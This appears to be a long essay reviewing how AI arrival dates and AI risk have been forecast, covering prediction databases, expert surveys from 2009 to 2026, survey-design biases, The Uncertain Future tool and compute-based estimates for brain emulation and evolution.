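Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had not actually compared experts with non-experts. Their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but it had one for predictions that relied on "expert authority", with 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date would have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers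 could have counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, which nobody could have found if they had not published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers here are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
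|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, though they are very small. AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers, so the 54% is probably seven people. In predictions made since 2000, the median date for AI's arrival was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

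The 18-year gap is hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the explanation that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it, which leaves their field with more optimists. It also allows that AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't. Selection must account for some of the gap, but progress since 2015 has made a prediction of 2033 look much more plausible, so the second explanation deserves more weight than the page gave it.

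After the correction, the claim that experts predict no better than amateurs no longer has support, though nobody has shown that they predict better. The findings that predictors disagree, that they lack feedback, and that the Maes-Garreau law fails all still hold. Predictions also still cluster weakly around twenty years ahead in every group except the one labelled "other".

### Who makes predictions in public

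Even a perfectly coded database would contain only the predictions people chose to publish. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, of which Wang and Potter's collection was a small part. More importantly, someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in two hundred, so published predictions probably skew early.

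The way researchers collect predictions can add to this bias. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* notes that the database originally included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor. Several entries of "70 years" came from a group who apparently had to choose between 70 years, much later and never, and the database included only the "70 years" answers. Predictions counted this way mostly reflect the year the questioner happened to ask about.

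AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect by comparing public statements with polls of similar people, who answer even if they have nothing exciting to say. The median dates in the polls were later, by something like a decade or less. Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which may be due in large part to those who made public predictions. All six predictions in the database from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, but when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 experts in 1972, they divided roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts.

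Disagreement among experts is also an unreliable measure of how wrong their predictions are. Armstrong and Sotala argued that when large groups of experts contradict one another, their opinions can't come from expertise and we should discount them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reasonably replies that many individual predictions must be wrong, but the collection may still be informative. Some of the disagreement is also only apparent, because researchers meant different things by human-level AI. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, while Nils Nilsson thought of one that could do about 80% of human jobs. A single date also hides how unsure its author was, so two people with medians of 2030 and 2080 might largely agree if both had said "probably this century". Agreement would not have proved much either, since everyone could have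 been making the same mistake.

### Kurzweil's date of 2029

Kurzweil wrote that one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" was that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala thought this timeline prediction was already in a checkable form, but it still needs rules about who judges and for how long before anyone can settle it. Fooling a casual judge for five minutes is much easier than fooling a suspicious expert for two hours.

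Kurzweil's argument combined several of the six methods. He took the outside view when he grouped biological evolution, technology and computing as instances of one accelerating process. From this he built a causal model of the time remaining until AI, with Moore's law as a key input. Armstrong and Sotala remarked that the main evidence for the accuracy of the underlying law was Kurzweil's own expertise.

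Suppose chips had improved on schedule but nobody had discovered that large neural networks become so capable when they learn from enormous amounts of text. Machines would probably still be poor at conversation. So the predicted date assumes that the necessary ideas turn up at about the time the hardware is ready. A critic in 2012 could have accepted everything Kurzweil said about computers and still rejected that assumption.

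He could get no feedback on his prediction for 2029, but his many predictions about earlier years give him a track record by which to judge his expertise. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) included the predictions from his 1999 book among the five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded more generally that experts are overconfident, that models do better than expert judgement, and that all types of prediction need more uncertainty.

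Kurzweil's date of 2029 also shows how easy it is to see a bias in a single case. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 that year, which fits the Maes-Garreau law. Anyone who repeated his date between 2004 and 2013 was predicting AI 16 to 25 years ahead, even though the date itself never changed.

A reader who followed the procedure in 2012 would have been much less sure of 2029 than Kurzweil was, but the procedure gave no reason to think that the right date was later. Three years before the deadline, chatbots routinely hold conversations, and whether Kurzweil wins his bet may depend mostly on how strict the judges are. Bad predictions can be too late as well as too early, so the poor record of AI predictions was not a reason to expect AI in the distant future, though sceptics often treated it as one.

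### Forecasting skill in 2026

Forecasting has become more rigorous since 2012, at least over short periods. Tournaments now score people on hundreds of questions, and the best, known as superforecasters, reliably do better than the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is an impressive advantage, but a date twenty years away is about 24 times as distant as 300 days.

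AI systems have now roughly caught up with superforecasters. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone.

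This objection does not apply to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in the same season. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to rule out chance. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about a quarter of 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points, or about 18% less probability. The four best individuals were still human, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best bots.

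Forecasters have shown this skill only on questions that resolve within months, and there are good reasons to doubt that it extends to decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that nobody can go through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving when each round takes twenty years. Short-range forecasters may also learn habits that mislead them over longer periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. That assumption is usually right over three months, and Metaculus includes a version of it in the instructions for its own bots, but it could be badly wrong over thirty years.

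This habit seems especially bad when the subject is AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. Some experts regard all these misses as a single piece of bad luck, because AI abilities tend to rise together and someone who underestimates one will underestimate the others. Alternatively, the method that usually wins, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little, may work less well for AI than trusting a big idea such as the steady gains from building larger models. If so, Kurzweil's way of reasoning was better suited to AI than its critics thought.

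Evidence on long-range forecasting is very thin. Astral Codex Ten cites only one encouraging study, which tested only human forecasters, on predictions made 25 years ahead. AI may eventually allow a better test. Researchers could remove all knowledge of modern events from a model, ask it to forecast what came next and compare its answers with what happened. This would provide the feedback on long-range forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, though the model would still have no earlier arrival of human-level AI to practise on.

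## Surveying experts about dates and outcomes

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them. In a poll, the researcher chooses whom to ask, so polls include people who would never have written a book or placed a bet. But some of the people asked won't answer, and the answers of the rest can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The Oxford poll of January 2011

The Future of Humanity Institute polled attendees of the January 2011 conference where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hassabis spoke. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. To count as human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine had to be able to take over even work that calls for common sense, social skills or scientific creativity. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing,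 assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

Someone who answers 2025, 2045 and 2120 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI thinks it is as likely as not to exist by 2045, but could come twenty years sooner or many decades later. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The dates given for a 50% chance varied widely. About half were 2050 or earlier, the middle half ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought HLMI would never come.

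Respondents also gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The answers had two peaks, one at each extreme. Many individuals put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the peaks don't simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists. These respondents think a great deal depends on how AI turns out and don't know whether it will go well or badly.

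The respondents were split roughly evenly over how brain-like the first such system would be. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. With so few answers, the difference from an equal three-way split was not statistically significant. The respondents also gave industry, academia and the military similar chances of developing such a system first.

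Sandberg and Bostrom could check the answers to the last question within a month. Respondents gave the probability that IBM's computer Watson would win its upcoming match on the television quiz Jeopardy against the show's greatest human champions, which it did. Their answers ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%.

A question like this can reveal whether people are badly out of touch with current technology. A median of 5% would have been a reason to distrust their other answers. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. An answer of 64.5% scores about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

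But the result of a single match can't show whether a forecaster had good judgement or was lucky. The most confident respondents got the best scores, though if Watson's real chance of winning was 65%, they were overconfident. Having 35 respondents doesn't help much, because they all forecast the same match. Watson also already existed, and the match was only a month away. To check whether things the respondents called 65% likely happened about 65% of the time, Sandberg and Bostrom would have needed dozens of such questions, some about events years ahead. They advised treating all the results very cautiously.

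### Two polls to compare

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, who answered on paper and not anonymously. The median years they gave for a 50% chance were 2030 for a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, imagining $100 billion of extra funding changed the dates by only a few years. (A typo made this $1 billion on some forms.) The respondents now seem to have underestimated the effect of money, since much of the progress since then has come from larger and more expensive models.

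Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran the biggest of the early polls and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked for the same three years as the 2011 poll but defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

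| Group | Replies (response rate) | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 (unknown) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | – |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 (41%) | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | – |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
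| Most-cited authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All four Müller and Bostrom groups | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The overall median of 2040 reflects the replies of participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the total. The median in every other group was 2048 or 2050. The mix of respondents also affected the outcome estimates. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives about a one in three chance that HLMI turns out "bad" or "extremely bad", but the figure among the most-cited authors was 21%. For "extremely bad" alone, the average across the two mainly technical groups (the Greek association and the most-cited authors) was about 7%.

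The 2075 median in the 90% column may be too early. For that question, 28 people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. If they also left them out of the medians, counting them as later than any date would make the median later. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a 10% chance of still not having HLMI by 2075, or even 2100, seemed too low.

Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and 75% within thirty years. The most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Only about 40% of respondents selected artificial neural networks, the approach behind today's leading systems, while more selected cognitive science.

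### Who is asked, and who replies

Surveys of different audiences can produce answers decades apart. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, the typical participant at the AGI-09 conference gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

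Estimates of danger vary just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI destroying humanity are presumably more worried than most, but the questions were also worded slightly differently and AI had advanced since 2023.

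Even a survey of well-chosen experts can be skewed by who replies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away, they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing people expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle much. Their invitation to the most-cited authors also mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which probably put off sceptics like Dreyfus.

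AI Impacts has tried harder to avoid this problem in its surveys, run since 2016, of people who publish in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were offered payment. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most convincingly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so an influx of worried people can't explain that figure. However, about 85% of the researchers never replied, and nobody knows exactly what they think.

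### Tasks, jobs, years and probabilities

AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than either Oxford poll, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This probably explains much of the gap between the median of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's poll and 2061 in the 2016 survey. A machine could match a typical member of most professions long before it could work more cheaply than the best surgeon.

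The surveys also contain a striking inconsistency. AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents a different question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should also be able to do all occupations. Respondents nevertheless put the second milestone much later:

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
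|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 after screening (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* notes that in the year after the 2022 survey, the date for tasks moved by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The newest figures are from December 2024, though AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is still 56 years. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of software, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and judges. Someone who has seen only the 2042 date has missed a much later answer to nearly the same question.

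A pollster must also decide whether to fix the probabilities and ask for years, as Sandberg and Bostrom did, or to fix the years and ask for probabilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked for probabilities tended to imply later dates than people asked for years, although someone with consistent views would give matching answers to both questions. AI Impacts therefore uses both versions and combines them.

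Combining individual forecasts takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes fitting a smooth curve to the few points each person gave, then merging everyone's curves into one. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 95%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 42% but the median is 20%, so the date at which the experts' combined forecast reaches 50% depends on which one the analyst uses. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 was the median of the years people wrote down, which is another reason not to read the early and late figures as one series.

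### The chance of a very bad outcome

Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes resembles one from 2023, which also asked people to assume that HLMI would exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports average probabilities of 23% for an "extremely good" outcome and 29% for one that was good on balance, close to the 24% and 28% of a decade earlier. The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, half the earlier 18%. The earlier average was high because so many respondents came from the AGI and philosophy conferences. The most-cited authors in that poll gave just 8%, so the drop doesn't show that researchers had become less worried.

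In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also asked the 2023 respondents the separate question about extinction or similar disempowerment. It had three versions, with medians of 5% or 10%. The average for the basic version was 16.2%, which is odd because the figure for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%, and extinction is presumably one of those outcomes. People may give a disaster a higher probability when they consider it alone than when they have to divide 100% between it and four other outcomes.

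In December 2024 the median for the basic version was 10%, up from 5% the year before. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because people favour round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%, and the average for the basic version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The disagreement is more striking. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

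Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that such questions inflate the danger. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes the best evidence for this, a 2023 experiment in which the institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others, who first saw examples of rare events such as dying from lightning and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

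AI Impacts replies that this effect has been observed only once, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These are fair points, but the effect is so large that answers of 5% and 10% are better read as signs of serious concern than as measurements. The answers do show that some people who work on AI are worried.

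Working on AI may not make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. One could give more weight to experts who know the arguments, but some of them studied those arguments because they were already worried.

Newer polls often produce similar numbers for quite different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which humanity would survive. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050,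 three mathematics professors answered 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some, whom a median would leave out, thought too little was known to give a number.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks language models the AI Impacts question. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the models were trained on text in which people discuss this subject.

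### The early dates in late 2026

The newest polls on dates use looser definitions and smaller samples than AI Impacts, and give much earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, meaning a system that matches or beats a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer was therefore around 2030, although about half also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

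The Forecasting Research Institute has been following a panel of experts since June 2025, and the first reports of its results show that even a careful survey is easy to misread. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each round. The institute at first presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked respondents what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Respondents who were certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of the panel would still call it rapid, would have given the same answer. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

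The best reason to prefer some of these groups over others is the accuracy of their shorter-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Half of that group expected HLMI by 2030.

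The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need more than ten years to solve long-standing mathematical problems, but Alpoge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi reported in *AI #196*, came after three years. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents for a milestone that would mean HLMI was at most five years away, and one respondent's suggestions included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If AI has now reached that level, this respondent should expect HLMI by about 2031.

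None of the early medians has been proved wrong yet. AGI-09 participants gave only a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, so the lack of one that year counted very little against them. The medians of 2040 and 2050 may still turn out to be right, but they now look more likely to be too late than too early. The models of 2026 already do much of the programming at leading AI companies, and forecasters' recent errors have mostly been to expect slower progress than occurred. So far the AGI researchers' 2040 seems closer than the most-cited authors' 2050, although in 2013 it would have been reasonable to discount the earlier date as the view of enthusiasts.

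## Building a forecast from parts

Readers can't tell from a survey answer of "2045" whether the respondent thought hard about computer chips, neuroscience and the risk of nuclear war or picked a year that sounded reasonable. Some of the early researchers tried instead to estimate each part of the problem separately and calculate what date the parts implied. People who disagreed about the date could then find out which part they disagreed about.

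### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute paid for The Uncertain Future, a web application that let anyone make a forecast like this. The institute's note accompanying the code, *Uncertain Future*, credits seven people, including Salamon, who did most of the work in the summer of 2008. The institute announced the application in December 2009.

The application asked users how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, how likely a nuclear war or other catastrophe was, and how much faster science would progress if parents could select embryos for intelligence. It showed experts' opinions next to the questions, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear war could use an expert's estimate. For most questions, users entered a best guess and how unsure they were, and the application turned these into a probability distribution.

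The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains why most of these distributions were log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Suppose a user thinks matching a brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, give or take a factor of 100, so 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> seem about equally plausible. An ordinary bell curve centred on 10<sup>17</sup> and wide enough to include 10<sup>19</sup> would put almost half its probability on negative numbers, which make no sense here.

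The application combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to the ones it affects. In the continuous-time kind, a change can happen at any moment, and how likely it is depends on the current state of whatever affects it. For example, once embryo selection had produced smarter scientists, AI would become more likely to arrive in each following year. The calculation ran until it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070.

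In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained why they preferred distributions to stories. The best-known futurists each confidently described one future, while others were just as confident of a different one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that Moore's law lasts until 2030, a 50% chance that 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second are enough, and an 80% chance that no disaster interrupts research. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. This storyline has about a three in four chance of being wrong, even though no other combination of answers is more likely. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that, for many users, the main storyline had less than half of the total probability.

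The multiplication is wrong if the assumptions are linked. With the same three numbers, the chance of the whole storyline could be anything from zero to 50%. The Uncertain Future treated users' uncertainty about each quantity as independent, which its makers admitted was unrealistic. For example, if an emulation has to copy every neuron in detail, it will need both better computers and better scanners. If each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that both are ready is 25% when they are independent, but 50% when the same fact about the brain decides both. Someone who is too optimistic about technology in general will also err in the same direction on every question. In forecasts of this kind, treating linked parts as independent usually makes the range of dates too narrow.

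A forecast can also fail by leaving out a route to the outcome. The application divided human-level AI into programs that copied the brain in detail and programs that people designed from a theory of intelligence. Today's language models fit neither description well, since their makers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text without copying a brain or having such a theory. A user could have put them in the second category, but that category prompted users to estimate how soon somebody would find the theory.

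In *The Uncertain Future*, a discussion of the tool on LessWrong, one user reported a median date of about 2029 for the first major upheaval of any kind. In the user's forecast, the later the upheaval came, the more likely it was to be AI rather than a disaster. The user didn't fully believe the results, partly because the form didn't let them enter some of their opinions. For example, it assumed that embryo selection would speed research up, but the user thought parents might choose badly and slow it down.

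Other users had trouble with the software itself, such as boxes that reverted to their old values. *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011) announced that the institute had made the code public, but the application needed Java to run in a web browser. By 2013 a reader had asked for a version without Java, because Java in browsers was "effectively dead".

### How much computing a brain needs

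The question about the brain had the widest range of plausible answers, and the arithmetic that turns an answer into a date is simple. If the computing power that people can afford grows tenfold every *D* years, the wait until it reaches a required level is

*D* × log<sub>10</sub>(required power ÷ power available now).

Bostrom had made this sort of calculation in 1997, when the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out how much computation it took to imitate the retina and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Bostrom's upper estimate, from counting the signals that pass between neurons, was about 10<sup>17</sup>. Moravec's figure implied that the best supercomputers would match the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's implied 2015 to 2024. Bostrom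 thought the true requirement could not be much higher than his estimate, but he trusted Moore's law to hold for only about another fifteen years.

Emulating a particular person's brain might take far more. In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop at Oxford where most of the experts thought an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. The roadmap that followed gives the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run an emulation in real time:

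| What the emulation includes | Operations per second | If ordinary computers' trend continues | If supercomputers' trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 |

Computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years on the slower trend and every 3.7 years on the faster one, so a tenfold error moves the date by only that many years. The top and bottom rows differ by seven factors of ten, which is about 45 years on the slower trend. Even someone who knew exactly how fast computers would improve could not have narrowed the range of dates to less than a few decades without learning more about the brain. A billion-dollar project would bring the dates forward by 19 years on the slower trend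 and 11 on the faster one.

### Sandberg's simulated futures

These dates are only for computers. An emulation would also need a way to scan the brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg (2014) added both in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs picked a level of detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and a future course for computing power. It also picked a date within thirty years for serious work on scanning to start, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once the computers, scanner and neuroscience were all ready, so if they were ready in 2050, 2035 and 2062 respectively, the run gave a date of 2062.

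The median was 2064, the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely "the author's own guesses", and precise output from guessed inputs is another warning sign. A good test is to change part of the model and run it again. With a different set of data on past computers, the median became 2059. The main version assumed that growth in computing power would eventually level off. When Sandberg assumed instead that it would never stop, the median moved to 2115. This apparently more optimistic assumption gave a much later date because the new curve followed the slow long-term trend and missed the faster progress since 2000.

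Sandberg wrote that these alternatives did not drastically change his conclusions. This is hard to accept for the date, since the medians in the two cases are 56 years apart. The medians also leave out the runs in which computers never became good enough. These were 20% of the runs in the main version, and including them would move the median to around 2070. With the other data set they were 51%, so in that version emulation would more likely than not never arrive. Sandberg did not regard these percentages as serious estimates of whether emulation is possible.

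The model was more useful for thinking about the period just before emulation arrived. In 56% of the successful runs, computers were ready last. People would then have plenty of warning, because researchers could already have emulated smaller animals. In 35%, neuroscience came last. A breakthrough could then come suddenly in a field that seemed to have stalled, when computers could already run huge numbers of emulations. So anyone deciding whether to prepare for a gradual or a sudden change had a reason to watch neuroscience as well as computers.

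### How fast algorithms improve

A better algorithm can do the work of a faster computer. OpenAI later defined algorithmic efficiency in these terms, as a reduction in the computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. A method that needs half as much is worth as much as chips that are twice as fast. In 2013 nobody had good figures for how quickly this happened across different fields, so Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected what she could find. Her six areas, with chess and Go shown separately, were:

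| Area | Rate of progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | None, since the competitions used fixed hardware |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half of the progress |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
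| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Scheduling and similar planning problems | Speed of some programs roughly doubled each year | None, since the tests used modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Grace thought the true figure was probably lower, because people write about problems where progress has been impressive. The annual doubling in planning problems, for example, came from an area that had attracted attention for its fast progress. The competitions on logic problems, which the organisers had planned before anyone knew the results, showed much slower gains.

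The units used to measure progress can also affect whether it seems to be slowing down. Grace pointed out that improving a translation program by one percentage point probably matters more when it is already 90% accurate than when it is 30% accurate. Percentages therefore understated progress in machine learning. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* notes that nobody has updated Grace's findings for developments since 2013, and that machine learning has made more progress since then. The study therefore offers the least information about machine learning, the area that turned out to matter most for AI, though nobody could reasonably have expected more in 2013.

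### Evolution as evidence

Estimates based on the brain assume that engineers will find the right program once they have the hardware. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that evolution gives some reason to expect this. If a blind process produced human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. If other methods failed, they could imitate evolution on a computer.

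Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power would be needed in the worst case, which was simulating evolution. They put the number of neurons in all the insects alive at one time at about 10<sup>24</sup>, and allowed ten times as many, or 10<sup>25</sup>, for all animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution within a year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron had to be. (Their inputs seem to give 10<sup>34</sup> for the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough.

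Engineers could avoid much of this work. For example, they would not have to evolve immune systems, and they could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. An estimate this uncertain can't provide a date, though it can show that brute-force evolution is impractical if engineers avoid none of the work.

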